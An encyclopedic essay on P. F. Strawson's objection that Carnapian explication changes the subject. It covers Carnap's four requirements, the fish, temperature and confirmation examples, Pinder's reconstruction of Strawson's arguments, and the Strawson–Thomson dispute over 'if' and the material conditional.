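# Strawson's change-of-subject objection to explication and Carnap's reply

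## Explication and the dispute over philosophical clarification

To explicate a vague concept is to replace it, for some purpose, with a more exact one. Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), a German-born philosopher and a leading member of the Vienna Circle of logical empiricists, described this method most fully in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Zoologists did this to the everyday word "fish", and physicists did it to the everyday word "warmer". Carnap thought that philosophers should do the same with words such as "probability" and "true".

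The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson (1919–2006) objected that explication often leaves the philosophical problem unsolved. He argued that someone puzzled by an ordinary concept wants to understand that concept, so responding with a different one, however exact, changes the subject. Strawson's criticism and Carnap's reply appeared in the same volume in 1963. Philosophers still disagree about whose argument was stronger, and about whether one can answer a question by improving its terms.

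### What Carnap meant by explication

Carnap needed explication for a book about evidence. Scientists say that an experiment confirms a theory, or that present data confirm quantum theory to a much higher degree than the data of twenty years ago did. Other scientists understand these statements well enough for their work, but nobody had explained exactly what "confirm" means in them. The book's opening chapter, also published separately in Czech translation as *O explikaci* (1968), discusses this kind of task in general.

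Carnap wrote that explication "consists in transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact ...", but at once amended "transforming" to "replacing". Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, description and enlightenment*, stress the amendment because it means that Carnap was offering a new concept and not merely refining the old one. The inexact concept, the *explicandum*, may come from everyday speech or from an earlier stage of a science. The exact concept proposed to replace it, the *explicatum*, needs explicit rules of use, for example a definition that gives it a place in a system of scientific concepts.

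Most scientific questions, such as what 3 times 5 is or what happens when an electric current passes through water, have exact terms and exact answers. An explication starts from an inexact concept (otherwise there would be no need for one) and has to produce an exact one. Carnap argued that a proposed explicatum therefore has no clear-cut answer to match, and that it makes no good sense to ask whether it is right or wrong. One can ask whether it is satisfactory, and whether a rival is more so.

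Carnap held that a problem of explication should be stated carefully even though it cannot be stated exactly. He thought the philosopher must make the explicandum clear enough for practical purposes before proposing an explication, meaning that a listener can correctly predict how the speaker will understand the term in most simple, ordinary cases. He complained that philosophers often skip this step and try to answer questions such as "What is causality?" or "What is justice?" without first checking that the words in them are clear enough.

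A philosopher clarifies an explicandum by giving a few examples of the intended use, a few of uses to set aside, and some informal explanation. If the explicandum is "salt", the philosopher says that the word is to have its household sense, not the wide sense it has in chemistry. The philosopher gives an explication only by then replacing the word with "sodium chloride", or "NaCl". With "true", the philosopher sets aside "a true friend" and "a true democracy" and keeps the sense in which a report or a statement is true, roughly "accurate" or "not mistaken". Only then does the philosopher introduce an explicatum, such as the definition of truth that the logician Alfred Tarski gave for formal languages. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, accordingly divides the process into two phases and points out that the clarifying phase does not yet use the new system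 of concepts.

### The four requirements

Carnap laid down four requirements on an explicatum.

1. Similarity. In most cases in which people have so far used the explicandum, they can use the explicatum. The likeness need not be close, and "considerable differences are permitted".
2. Exactness. The rules for using the explicatum have an exact form, so that it fits into a well-connected system of scientific concepts.
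3. Fruitfulness. The explicatum is useful for stating general truths. These are empirical laws if the concept is an empirical one, and theorems if it belongs to logic.
4. Simplicity. The explicatum is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Carnap's four requirements are matters of degree, and an explicatum has to meet each one sufficiently. Simplicity matters least. Scientists use complicated concepts when they are useful, and simplicity decides only between candidates that are otherwise about equally good. Carnap measured a concept's simplicity by the form of its definition and the form of the laws in which it occurs.

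The other requirements are less definite than they look. Carnap never precisely defined exactness, though according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* he was sympathetic to a proposal by the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess. Naess proposed that one expression is more precise than another if its admissible interpretations are some, but not all, of the other's. Fruitfulness is hard to measure by counting the laws that contain a concept, since anyone can raise the count by making trivial changes to one of them. Carnap also didn't specify in which respects the new concept has to resemble the old, which is why commentators often find similarity the most contentious of the four requirements.

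### Fish

Carnap understood the prescientific word "fish" to mean roughly an animal that lives in water, which included whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, for which Carnap used the Latin word *piscis* to avoid confusion. It covers cold-blooded vertebrates that breathe through gills, so it excludes whales and seals. The two concepts do not coincide even approximately.

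Carnap held that zoologists changed a rule of language when they stopped classifying whales as fish, although it is natural to say they discovered that whales are not fish. In his view, people who had called whales fish were using the word correctly. Factual discoveries gave zoologists a reason to change the rule, but they could have decided otherwise. Carnap imagined a rival concept, just as exact as the zoologists' *piscis*, that included whales and seals and so stayed much closer to everyday usage. Zoologists had no use for it, because animals that live in water turn out to have little else in common. Cold-blooded vertebrates with gills share many other properties, so zoologists can make more generalizations about them.

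Zoologists preferred their concept of fish because it was more fruitful, even though the rival concept was more similar to the old one. The rival was just as exact, so exactness could not have decided between them. By Naess's measure, the zoologists did something other than make "fish" more precise. If the old word plainly covered whales, then a concept that excludes them was never one of its admissible interpretations, and the zoologists moved the word's boundary as well as sharpening it.

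The International Astronomical Union did something similar in 2006, when its members voted on a definition of "planet". A planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto, which had been classified as a planet until then, failed the last condition. The vote clearly shows that the definition was partly a matter of decision.

Carnap's claim is that zoologists no longer need the everyday concept of fish, because they can say most of what they used to say with it by using the new concept, Piscis, often in a differently built sentence. He did not mean that "Piscis" can replace "fish" wherever it occurs, since the meanings differ too much. Brun remarks that the everyday concept remains perfectly good for fishmongers. So "fruitful" in this example means fruitful for zoology, and whether the same standard suits people with other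 purposes is a further question.

### Warmer and temperature

Carnap's other main example goes through three kinds of concept. A classificatory concept, such as "warm", sorts things into a few groups. A comparative concept, such as "warmer", orders them. A quantitative concept, such as temperature, assigns them numbers. Carnap thought the language of science often develops in that order, and each kind lets scientists describe things more precisely and state more powerful laws than the one before.

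Take "warmer" in its old sense, which rests on how things feel to the skin, and let temperature be its explicatum. Similarity then comes to this: in most cases in which one thing feels warmer than another, its temperature is higher. There are exceptions. Suppose that I walk into a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and then from the cold. The room may feel warmer the second time although the thermometer shows the same temperature, or even a slightly lower one. Nobody takes this as evidence against the concept of temperature. We say that we thought the room was warmer and that we were mistaken. In saying so, Carnap observed, we have changed what "warmer" means, from a comparison of sensations to "having a higher temperature". (Strawson also used warmth as an example, in arguing that a scientific replacement can leave a puzzle unsolved.)

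Carnap did not require the converse to hold, even in most cases. Two things often feel equally warm when their temperatures differ a little, because a thermometer detects smaller differences than skin. One could define temperature so that things have the same temperature whenever we feel no difference in warmth between them. This concept would be closer to the explicandum than the one physicists use, but it would be very inconvenient because its definition and laws would be more complicated. Carnap took that as a good reason to prefer the physicists' concept.

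Exact rules of measurement are not enough to make a quantity worth keeping. Carnap noted that psychologists sometimes define a quantity by an exact description of tests, look for laws that connect it with other quantities, find none, and drop it. If temperature had entered into no important laws, physicists would have dropped it too, leaving the comparative concept "warmer", defined by whether mercury expands, as the only explicatum.

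### A philosophical case

Carnap's treatment of confirmation gives a fairer idea of what explication can do in philosophy than his examples of fish and temperature, because only confirmation is a philosophical problem.

In 1945 the philosopher of science Carl Hempel showed that some harmless-looking principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Any statement E confirms itself. Whatever confirms a claim also seems to confirm any stronger claim that implies it, so E confirms "E and H", where H is any statement. And whatever confirms a claim seems to confirm everything that follows from it, so E confirms H.

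According to the *Methodology* supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap answered by distinguishing two explicata. P(H) is the probability of H, and P(H | E) is its probability given E.

- E *absolutely* confirms H if P(H | E) is greater than some fixed threshold.
- E *incrementally* confirms H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H).

Evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1 per cent to 10 per cent confirms it incrementally, but does not confirm it absolutely if the threshold is 50 per cent. In Hempel's argument, the step from E to "E and H" is sound if "confirms" means "raises the probability of" (provided that E was not already certain and does not rule H out). The step from "E and H" to H is sound if "confirms" means "makes highly probable". Neither meaning makes both steps sound, so the paradox disappears. Carnap admitted in 1962 that he had conflated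 the two concepts in parts of the book's first edition.

An admirer of explication can fairly call this a solved philosophical puzzle. A sceptic can reply that Carnap's important step was noticing that people use "confirm" in two different ways, and that one can notice this by paying attention to how people talk, without replacing any concept.

### The rival method

Strawson and the other Oxford philosophers of the 1950s worked by paying attention to how people talk. When a problem arose about knowledge, such as whether I can know that there is a table in this room, they thought the main task was to describe how people use expressions such as "I know" and "Do you see...?" in ordinary situations. On this view, the philosopher's concepts are already in good working order, but we lack a clear view of how they work.

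Strawson saw this method and Carnap's as two successors to a programme that had failed. Earlier in the century, Bertrand Russell and others had held that many sentences mislead us because their grammar conceals their logical form, and that the remedy was an exact paraphrase that revealed it. Russell's best-known paraphrase turned "The F is G" into "There is one and only one F, and it is G". On this paraphrase, "The king of France is bald" is false because France has no king. Strawson became famous in 1950 for arguing that the sentence does not work this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* entry explains that he thought a hearer would not reply "That is false" but something like "You must be under a misapprehension". A speaker who uses "the king of France" in this way assumes that there is one rather than asserting it.

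Most attempts at exact paraphrase outside logic and mathematics ran into similar trouble. Overgaard (2010), in *Royaumont Revisited*, describes two responses, following an account by Strawson's Oxford colleague J. O. Urmson. Some philosophers thought ordinary language was too vague and muddled to paraphrase exactly, and set about constructing better languages. Others replied that our philosophical questions are about statements in the language we have, so a constructed language can at best help by comparison, and only for someone who has also studied ordinary usage carefully. This is Oxford's version of the history, and Russell published a reply to Urmson in 1959. But it does explain why the two camps had so much in common, since both had given up on exact paraphrase and still expected to make progress in philosophy by attending to language.

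Carnap's method includes description, in the informal clarification of the explicandum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave that phase little explicit attention because he was chiefly interested in building new concepts. Strawson's method is, roughly, to carry out that phase with great care, expecting that doing so will often solve the problem.

### Where and when the exchange took place

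Strawson made his criticism in "Carnap's Views on Constructed Systems versus Natural Languages in Analytic Philosophy", an essay in *The Philosophy of Rudolf Carnap* (1963), which Paul Arthur Schilpp edited for the Library of Living Philosophers. The book contains 26 essays by other philosophers, followed by Carnap's replies. Strawson's essay is on pages 503 to 518, according to the bibliography at Philosophie.ch, and Carnap's reply is on pages 933 to 940. Where one might expect "explication", Strawson often writes "rational reconstruction". Carnap had earlier used that term for whole theories and bodies of belief as well as single concepts, but had largely given it up by 1945.

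Strawson's essay and Carnap's reply were published in 1963, but Brun reports that Carnap wrote his replies in the mid-1950s and had finished them by October 1958. Strawson's essay must therefore have existed in some form by then.

Strawson also gave a closely parallel paper, "Analyse, science et métaphysique", at a colloquium on analytic philosophy at the Abbey of Royaumont, north of Paris. Overgaard found that commentators dated the colloquium anywhere from 1958 to 1961. Richard Rorty, who edited the English reprint of the paper, gave 1961, and Strawson guessed decades later that it had been in the early 1950s. Overgaard settled on 1958, relying on Quine and the publisher of the proceedings, among others. Marion's *Was Royaumont merely a dialogue de sourds?* (2018) gives the exact dates as 8 to 13 April 1958. The proceedings came out in French in 1962. Strawson therefore delivered the Royaumont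 paper about six months before the latest date at which Carnap can have finished replying to the essay, although neither the paper nor the reply was published for another four or five years.

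## Strawson's first argument: a scientific replacement leaves the puzzle unsolved

Strawson thought there was hardly anything to dispute if explication only prepares an idea for use in the formal or empirical sciences. As Schroeder and Preston point out, he doubted how far scientists really use concepts formalised in the way logicians prefer, but he accepted that an exact concept may replace a prescientific one for scientific purposes. Zoologists could keep Piscis and physicists could keep temperature. Strawson objected when philosophers offered such a concept to somebody with a philosophical problem about the old one.

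Strawson compared offering a scientific replacement to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the workings of the human heart. Even an excellent and accurate textbook would not help, because the man was wondering about love and jealousy, and the book is about valves and chambers. Strawson called such help "utterly irrelevant". On the next page he stated the point directly, writing that to lay down rules for exact and fruitful scientific concepts is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject".

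The comparison is a little unfair to Carnap. The two senses of "heart" are barely related, whereas Carnap required an explicatum to be similar to the concept it replaces, and temperature is closely related to warmth. If Strawson had offered only this comparison, a defender of explication could have replied that he had picked a bad explicatum. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson’s critique of explication as a method in philosophy*, complains that commentators usually stop at these two passages and so credit Strawson with little more than a slogan. Pinder reconstructs a fuller argument from the surrounding pages, starting from Strawson's view of what a philosophical problem is.

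### What Strawson asked of a solution

Strawson had in mind the experience of reflecting on a set of familiar concepts and feeling driven to a view that seems paradoxical or unacceptably strange. Pinder calls this a conceptual imbalance, in which reasoning that seems sound leads to a conclusion that seems unacceptable.

The old argument about dreaming is an example. Some dreams are indistinguishable from waking experience, so my present experience is compatible with my being in one. It seems to follow that I don't know I'm not dreaming, and therefore don't know I'm sitting in my armchair. Each step looks reasonable, yet surely I do know that I'm sitting in my armchair.

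Strawson thought that to solve such a problem, a philosopher must both restore the balance and diagnose the trouble, or in his words "show just how it has been upset". The philosopher can restore the balance by finding the step that fails or by showing that we can live with the conclusion. Someone who slaps the arm of his chair and insists that he knows he is sitting in it may be right, but he has not explained why the argument seemed to prove otherwise, and anyone who felt its pull before will still feel it.

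### The argument step by step

With that account of a solution in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Everyday concepts serve many purposes, and typical philosophical problems arise from the way these purposes interact.
2. To solve such a problem, one has to restore the balance and also explain what upset it.
3. A concept that scientists design to be fruitful for science serves a narrower range of purposes.
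4. For that reason nobody can restate the puzzle with the new concept. Either the reasoning no longer seems sound or the conclusion no longer seems unacceptable.
5. So whoever replaces the old concept with the new one removes the puzzle from view without explaining it, and has not solved the problem.

Strawson supported the claims about purposes by listing things people do with language, such as pleading in law courts, judging one another's characters, and describing how things look, sound and feel. Scientific uses are highly specialised by comparison, and he concluded that scientific language could not replace ordinary language in the drawing-room, the kitchen or the novel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Language Philosophy* illustrates the same outlook with the phrase "empty space". To a physicist it means a vacuum, while to other people it can mean a room with nothing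 in it or a stretch of land without buildings. The physicist's sense is more precise, but it doesn't help someone looking for a place to store a sofa.

Strawson did not quite spell out why the puzzle disappears when a concept serves narrower purposes, so this step is partly Pinder's. It requires only that a concept made for one kind of work lacks some of the uses that caused the puzzle. It does not require a sharp line between everyday and scientific concepts, which Carnap would have denied.

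### One plate, two hands

Strawson's own example was warmth. The same object can feel warm to one person and cold to another, and he asked whether it follows that the object is really neither. Pinder turns this question into an argument about two people, Jessica and Luke, who touch the same plate. The table shows that argument next to the one that results when "temperature" replaces "warm" and "cold".

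| With "warm" and "cold" | With "temperature" |
|---|---|
| The plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. | The plate feels to Jessica as if it has a high temperature, and to Luke as if it has a low one. |
| Nothing can be both warm and cold. | Nothing can have both a high and a low temperature. |
| There is no reason to say that just one of them is wrong. | There is no reason to say that just one of them is wrong. |
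| So the plate is not warm or cold, and has no property of that kind. | So the plate has no temperature. |

The left-hand argument is somewhat persuasive, since Jessica and Luke are both healthy and honest, and it would be arbitrary to prefer one hand to the other. But its conclusion is hard to accept, because people do succeed in warming plates before dinner.

The right-hand argument obviously fails at its third line. The rules for using "temperature" refer to thermometers, not to anyone's hand. If Jessica and Luke disagree about the plate's temperature, we can measure it, and at least one of them will turn out to be mistaken. The argument wrongly treats their sensations as authoritative.

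We have found a mistake only in the right-hand argument, but Jessica and Luke were puzzled by the left-hand one, so we can't yet conclude that their puzzle rested on a confusion. People can be flatly wrong about temperature because the rules for using the word don't refer to how things feel. This doesn't show that they can be wrong about warmth in the same way, since we may use "warm" partly to report how things feel. Carnap himself held that we change what "warmer" means when we let a thermometer correct us. This helps Strawson's case, because if we then call someone mistaken, we are using the new meaning, and what to say under the old one is still open.

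Even if we could carry the verdict back and establish that either Jessica or Luke is wrong about the plate's being warm, we would know which line of the left-hand argument is false, but not why it had seemed true. Nor would we know why it is odd to tell Luke he has made an error when all he did was touch a plate and say how it felt. The oddness comes from the part of our use of "warm" that physicists left out when they constructed "temperature". Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, defends explication against Strawson but sums up the complaint as "desertion does not constitute illumination".

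*The Old Problem Problem* (2026) separates the complaint that the philosopher has changed the subject from the complaint that, even if the subject is the same, the original problem remains unsolved. Suppose someone proved that "warm" and "temperature" had always been about the same property of the plate. The first complaint would no longer apply, but the left-hand argument would be just as puzzling as before. The second complaint is therefore harder to answer, and it gets its strength from Strawson's demand for a diagnosis.

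Strawson added that the scientific concept may bring new puzzles. Once we have one vocabulary for quantities and another for sensations, we can ask how these two ways of talking about the physical world are related. We may wonder, for instance, whether the warmth is in the plate, or whether the plate has only a temperature and the warmth is in us. People without a concept of temperature could hardly put the question that way. Strawson thought that showing how the exact concept works formally would not clear up this puzzle either.

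### What a solution might look like

A referee of Pinder's paper suggested that "warm" might express two concepts, one for an objective property of things and one for how they feel to somebody. Pinder sets the idea aside for the sake of exposition, but it shows what would satisfy Strawson. In the objective sense, nothing can be both warm and cold, but there is reason to say that just one of the two people is wrong. In the subjective sense, neither need be wrong, but the plate can be warm to Jessica and cold to Luke without contradiction. Neither sense makes both lines true. If we slide between them without noticing, that explains why each line seemed right.

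Carnap's treatment of Hempel's paradox works the same way, so an explicator can sometimes provide the kind of diagnosis Strawson wanted. But in both cases the diagnosis consists in showing how two senses of an ordinary word were confused, which requires continued attention to the ordinary word.

Science can instead help by explaining why the plate feels cold to Luke. Justus notes that changes in the body can make the same object feel warmer or colder. If Luke has just had his hands in hot water, that would explain the feeling. Strawson allowed that a philosopher might deal with such a puzzle by making plain the facts that lead us to ask about it. But the explanation refers to both the plate's temperature and how it feels, so someone who had replaced the vocabulary of feeling with that of thermometers could not state it.

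### Which explications the argument reaches

Pinder uses two distinctions to work out how much of Carnap's method the objection threatens. One, from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, concerns which requirement an explicator puts first when the requirements conflict. Fruitfulness-first explication keeps the new concept similar to the old one only as far as usefulness to science allows. Schupbach calls this "Carnapian", although Pinder leaves open whether it was exactly Carnap's view. Similarity-first explication keeps the new concept as close as possible to the old one, to clarify the old one, and accepts whatever fruitfulness results. Schupbach calls this "Oppenheimian", after a 1952 paper on factual support by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim.

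Strawson discussed both kinds, but aimed this argument only at the fruitfulness-first kind. The puzzle about the plate disappeared because physicists had no reason to preserve the part of "warm" that concerns feeling. A philosopher who wanted to stay close to "warm" would have reason to preserve that part, and the puzzle might well remain after the change.

Pinder distinguishes between full and partial explication. In a full explication, theorists replace the old concept with the new one in a particular context. In a partial explication, they introduce the new concept but also keep using the old one. A physicist who still finds it convenient to say "warmer" when theorising about pressure and volume has explicated the concept only partially. Even after a full explication, a physicist who has given up "warmer" in the laboratory can still use it at dinner to compare the potatoes with the carrots.

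Pinder argues that Strawson's objection works only against full explication. If we keep "warm" and add "temperature", we can still state the puzzle about the plate and work on it. We may even be better placed to do so, because we can compare the two concepts. On this reading, Strawson's objection applies only to explication that is both fruitfulness-first and full, and that is undertaken to solve a puzzle arising from the concept being replaced. A philosopher who sharpened only the concept of sensory experience in the dream argument, and left "know" alone, would not be changing the subject.

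This reading perhaps makes Strawson's claim too narrow. His sentence about changing the subject concerns "laying down the rules of use" of scientific concepts, and one can lay down rules for a new concept without giving up the old one. His remark about fresh puzzles also makes most sense if both vocabularies are in use. He can be read as making a strong claim and a weak one. The strong claim is that if we replace the concept, we can no longer state the problem, and this applies only to full explication. The weak claim, that a scientific definition does not by itself solve the problem, applies to partial explication too. The weak claim looks correct, but a defender of explication can accept it as long as the definition can contribute to a solution.

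Pinder says that Carnap and Quine can both be read as trying to solve philosophical problems by fully replacing a concept with one from science. Justus stresses that Carnap did not require anyone to eliminate the old concept. But Carnap did say that we have become used to letting the scientific concept overrule the prescientific one whenever they disagree, and that may be all Strawson needs. The puzzle about the plate arises where how the plate feels and what the thermometer reads can differ. If we always go by the thermometer in those cases, then even if everybody goes on using the word "warm", the prescientific concept no longer has any independent role in the one place where the philosopher wanted to understand it.

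### Testing the premises

Strawson said only that typical philosophical problems are perplexities, and he named two other aims for philosophy. One is to explain why we have the concepts we do, by asking what makes them natural for creatures like us (he did not mean a history of the words). The other is to examine our concepts for their own sake, even when there is no puzzle to solve. These aims do not weaken his argument. For example, a concept of warmth that is not tied to the skin does not help explain why human beings have one that is.

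The trouble comes from problems that Strawson's list omits. Pinder sees little reason to think that all philosophical problems are paradoxes, and suggests that even the problem of scepticism can be understood as a problem about knowledge itself, or about how to classify states of mind, rather than about our concept of knowledge. The astronomers who redefined "planet" were trying to solve a problem of classification, not to resolve a perplexity about the everyday concept, so it would be beside the point to complain that they had left one unresolved. Ethical questions about how we ought to act may not fit Strawson's description either.

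Justus makes a related point about the purpose of analysis. If a philosopher wants to describe what our words now mean, the ordinary concept matters, but Justus thinks surveys of usage and cognitive science are likely to be better guides to it than a philosopher's intuitions, which vary among philosophers and across cultures. If the philosopher wants better tools for finding things out, Justus thinks explication has by far the better record. That is a good reason to pursue explication, but it does little to answer Jessica and Luke, who did not ask for a better tool. So Strawson's argument holds for the problems he described, and how much of philosophy it covers depends on how many problems are like them. Strawson thought most were, but he gave no count.

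Requiring a solution to include a diagnosis, and not just identify the error, seems reasonable wherever the false step keeps its appeal. In other subjects, finding the error is often enough. When a schoolchild "proves" that 1 = 2, the teacher only has to point out that one line divides by zero, because the child has no lingering wish to divide by zero. But in the puzzle about the plate, people go on feeling that neither Jessica nor Luke has made a mistake, even after being told that one of the two must have. The requirement applies equally to everyone, including philosophers who use Strawson's own method.

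Scientific concepts need not stay narrower than everyday ones. Physicists developed the quantitative concept of temperature, but parents now use it to check for a fever, and cooks set ovens by it in the kitchen, Strawson's own example. Scientific concepts also have perplexities of their own. Schroeder and Preston, who side with Strawson, say that the history of formal and scientific concepts strongly suggests this. Such perplexities support Strawson's warning about fresh puzzles, but they also mean that a concept's scientific origin does not guarantee that it will be free from paradox. Strawson's argument requires only that the particular puzzle that troubled us does not reappear. Pinder accepts that this will typically be so when the new concept was designed for science, but is not sure that it always will.

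Pinder thinks we have to judge case by case whether the puzzle really disappears, by seeing whether we can naturally rebuild the argument with the new concept, so that it is clear why each step might seem sound and the conclusion unacceptable. Here are three candidates to replace "know" in the argument about dreaming.

Psychologists could offer tacit knowledge as a replacement for the ordinary concept of knowledge. Tacit knowledge is roughly information stored in some part of the mind, such as the visual system, whether or not it is true. My visual system probably stores information about the armchair regardless of whether I can distinguish waking from dreaming. The puzzle therefore doesn't arise for tacit knowledge, but someone who simply made the replacement would not have solved the puzzle about knowledge.

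Epistemologists could offer reliabilist knowledge, which depends on whether a reliable process produced the belief. My belief about the armchair may well have come from such a process, even though a vivid dream would feel the same. The puzzle again disappears without anyone diagnosing it. But epistemologists made this concept for philosophy, not science, so a concept's origin is at most a rough guide to whether introducing it will change the subject.

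The last candidate is a contextualist concept, on which the standard for "knowing" something shifts with the conversation. When we are discussing vivid dreams, the standard is very high, and I can truly say that I don't know I'm not dreaming. When somebody telephones to ask where I am, the standard is low, and I can truly say that I know I'm in my armchair. Each step of the argument is acceptable in some conversation, but the whole argument doesn't go through in any single one. So the puzzle can be rebuilt with this concept, which also supplies the diagnosis that we failed to notice the standard had moved.

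Pinder concludes that even a full explication might play an essential part in solving a problem of Strawson's kind, if the new concept gives rise to the same puzzle as the old one. Pinder does not claim that contextualism actually solves the problem of scepticism. Strawson could reply that the contextualist diagnosis is correct only if the people who feel the pull of the argument about dreaming really use "know" with a shifting standard. To find that out, we have to look at how people use the old concept rather than at the definition of the new one.

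## Strawson's second argument: a close model depends on describing ordinary usage

A defender of explication might try to solve the puzzle about Jessica and Luke with an exact concept that is closer to "warm" than "temperature" is because it keeps the part about feeling. This is similarity-first explication, which Strawson described as building a system in which some of the key concepts are "in important respects, very close to the ordinary concepts" that need clarifying.

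Strawson accepted that a close model can help to solve a philosophical problem. He did not call using one irrelevant or a change of subject, but argued only that the model contributes the smaller part of the solution.

### The argument from extra-systematic remarks

The definitions in a constructed system connect its terms with one another, but someone still has to explain, in words from outside the system, what the terms mean and how they relate to the words we already use. Strawson called these explanations extra-systematic remarks. He thought that when the aim is philosophical clarification, they "give life and meaning to the whole enterprise".

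1. The puzzle comes from the ordinary concept. A model can therefore clear it up only if the philosopher shows how the model agrees with that concept, and how it departs from it, wherever the puzzle arises.
2. To show this, the philosopher has to describe accurately how the ordinary concept works.
3. Such a description is what the Oxford philosophers were already trying to give, and it may solve the puzzle without any model.
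4. So the model "must remain ancillary".

Pinder illustrates this with an invented concept, warm′. An object is warm′ if a typical healthy person at room temperature would have a certain kind of sensation on touching it. A finished definition would have to say which sensation, and who counts as typical. If we replace "warm" with warm′ in the argument about the plate, the third line fails, because there is now a reason to say that just one of Jessica and Luke is wrong. The line seemed true because Jessica and Luke seem equally typical, and this explanation is the kind of diagnosis Strawson asked for.

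But the diagnosis helps Jessica and Luke only if their own word "warm" also depends on what a typical person would feel. Otherwise, the diagnosis is about a different puzzle. If their word does depend on this, they could have found that out without the invented word, by thinking about what people mean when they call a plate warm.

This argument works whether or not philosophers keep the old concept, so it applies to more cases than the first, which worked only if they gave it up. Pinder notes that Strawson could even extend the argument to concepts made for science. If one of those concepts did bear on a philosophical problem, Strawson could say that explaining how it did so was what solved the problem.

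The argument is weakest at its third step. Strawson wrote only that the description "may by itself achieve the sought-for resolution". Even if nobody can use a model without describing ordinary usage, it does not follow that the description alone resolves the problem. A case in which the model is exact and simple but the ordinary word is hard to describe helps show how much the model adds.

### "If" and the horseshoe

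Students of elementary logic learn to write "if p then q" as p ⊃ q, using a symbol called the horseshoe. This compound is truth-functional, meaning that whether it is true depends only on whether p is true and whether q is true. "Because" is not truth-functional, since knowing that Ann and Bob are both in Paris does not tell us whether Ann is there because Bob is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* entry traces the truth-functional treatment of "if" to the logic that Gottlob Frege published in 1879. Russell and the logical positivists, Carnap's circle, adopted it.

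The following table gives the rule for the horseshoe, using the example "If Tom marries Joan, Susan will be unhappy" from Thomson (1990), *In Defense of '⊃'*.

| p: Tom marries Joan | q: Susan is unhappy | p ⊃ q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The second row matches English, because if Tom marries Joan and Susan is delighted, whoever said the sentence was wrong. The last two rows are stranger, because p ⊃ q is true whenever Tom does not marry Joan, whatever happens to Susan. So p ⊃ q follows from "not p" alone, for any statement q. In English this gives the argument "Napoleon is dead. Therefore, if Napoleon is alive, Oxford is in France." p ⊃ q also follows from q alone, which the textbook *Logic 2* illustrates with an argument from "There won't be a nuclear war" to "If Russia attacks the US with nuclear weapons,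 there won't be a nuclear war."

One could simply conclude that "if" does not mean ⊃. But ordinary reasoning seems to lead to the same odd results without any symbols. Thomson imagines someone hearing that John is in Rapallo, an Italian seaside town, and replying that it follows that John is either in Rapallo or somewhere in the Shetlands, the islands north of Scotland. The reply is pointless, but it does follow. With one more step we have a puzzle of Strawson's kind:

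1. John is in Rapallo.
2. So John is either in Rapallo or in the Shetlands.
3. So if John is not in Rapallo, he is in the Shetlands.

We seem to infer sentences like 3 from sentences like 2 every day. If somebody tells us that John is in Oxford or London, we conclude that if he isn't in Oxford, he's in London. But a postcard from Rapallo is no reason to believe 3. The same reasoning would also show that if John is not in Rapallo, he is on the Moon.

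If we replace "if" with the horseshoe, both steps are valid and the conclusion is harmless. "John is not in Rapallo ⊃ John is in the Shetlands" is equivalent to line 2, and it is true simply because John is in Rapallo. But to explain why line 3 sounded absurd in English, we still have to say something about "if".

Strawson had tried to do so in *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952), in a chapter that compares the logician's symbols with ordinary words one by one. In the passage on "if", which Thomson quotes at length, Strawson wrote that we standardly use "if p then q" when we don't know whether p is true, or think it false, and likewise with q, but think that the step in reasoning from p to q would be "sound or reasonable". He concluded that "if p then q" entails p ⊃ q, but not the reverse, because p ⊃ q only rules out the case in which p is true and q is false, while "if p then q" also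 requires that the step from p to q be reasonable.

This description lets us say what goes wrong about John. If somebody tells me that he is in Oxford or London, I would still have that reason to believe "Oxford or London" after learning that he is not in Oxford, so the step from "he is not in Oxford" to "he is in London" is reasonable. But my only reason for believing "Rapallo or the Shetlands" is that I believe he is in Rapallo. If I learned that he wasn't there, I would have no reason left to think he was in the Shetlands. We tend to accept the step from "or" to "if" because people rarely say "or" when they know which of the two is true.

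This diagnosis uses ordinary words to describe ordinary words. The symbol helped us see that the step from 2 to 3 is valid for ⊃, so if the English argument fails there, it must be because "if" differs from ⊃. But we could not learn from the symbol what the difference was, or even that there was one. So far the example supports Strawson.

### A rival description of "if"

Thomson rejected Strawson's description in a paper he wrote in 1963 or 1964, about the time Strawson's essay on Carnap came out, but which was published only after Thomson's death. If a reasonable step from p to q were a condition for the truth of "if p then q", then "If Napoleon is alive, Oxford is in France" would be false. Thomson doubted that people would call it false. He thought that someone who knew no logic, asked to mark the sentence T, F or with a question mark, would choose the question mark. By contrast, "Susan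 is unhappy because Tom married Joan" is plainly false if she is unhappy in spite of the wedding.

Thomson suggested that asserting the sentence is odd, but the statement itself is not. When someone says "if p then q", we assume he has some reason for it and isn't in a position to tell us outright that p is false or that q is true. Suppose a mother has already decided to take her child to the circus, and says, "If you're good, I'll take you." She has said nothing false, but the child will naturally think the trip depends on good behaviour. On this view line 3 about John is true, and it sounds absurd because anyone who believed it for that reason should have said that John was in Rapallo.

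Thomson also argued that we should not read a speaker's reasons into what the speaker says. He imagined an astronomer who impresses his neighbours by announcing, "If I clap my hands, there will be an eclipse", but only when he knows one is due. The astronomer says it because there will be an eclipse anyway. His neighbours repeat it because they believe in magic. A third person, who knows nothing about eclipses but knows that the astronomer is careful of his reputation, says it because the astronomer's clapping would be good evidence that an eclipse is coming. Thomson thought that all three make the same statement for different reasons.

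He only half-heartedly recommended calling the odd sentences true. Most philosophers and linguists still reject the view that "if" has the same truth conditions as the horseshoe, but it has defenders. Breul (2021), in *'Deduction' versus 'inference' and the denotation of conditional sentences*, argues for a version of it and lists predecessors, including Strawson's Oxford colleague Paul Grice.

This disagreement partly supports Strawson's argument. He and Thomson accepted the same truth table, so neither could use it to refute the other. They had to argue about what people would say and what a hearer would assume, which is the kind of work Strawson thought essential.

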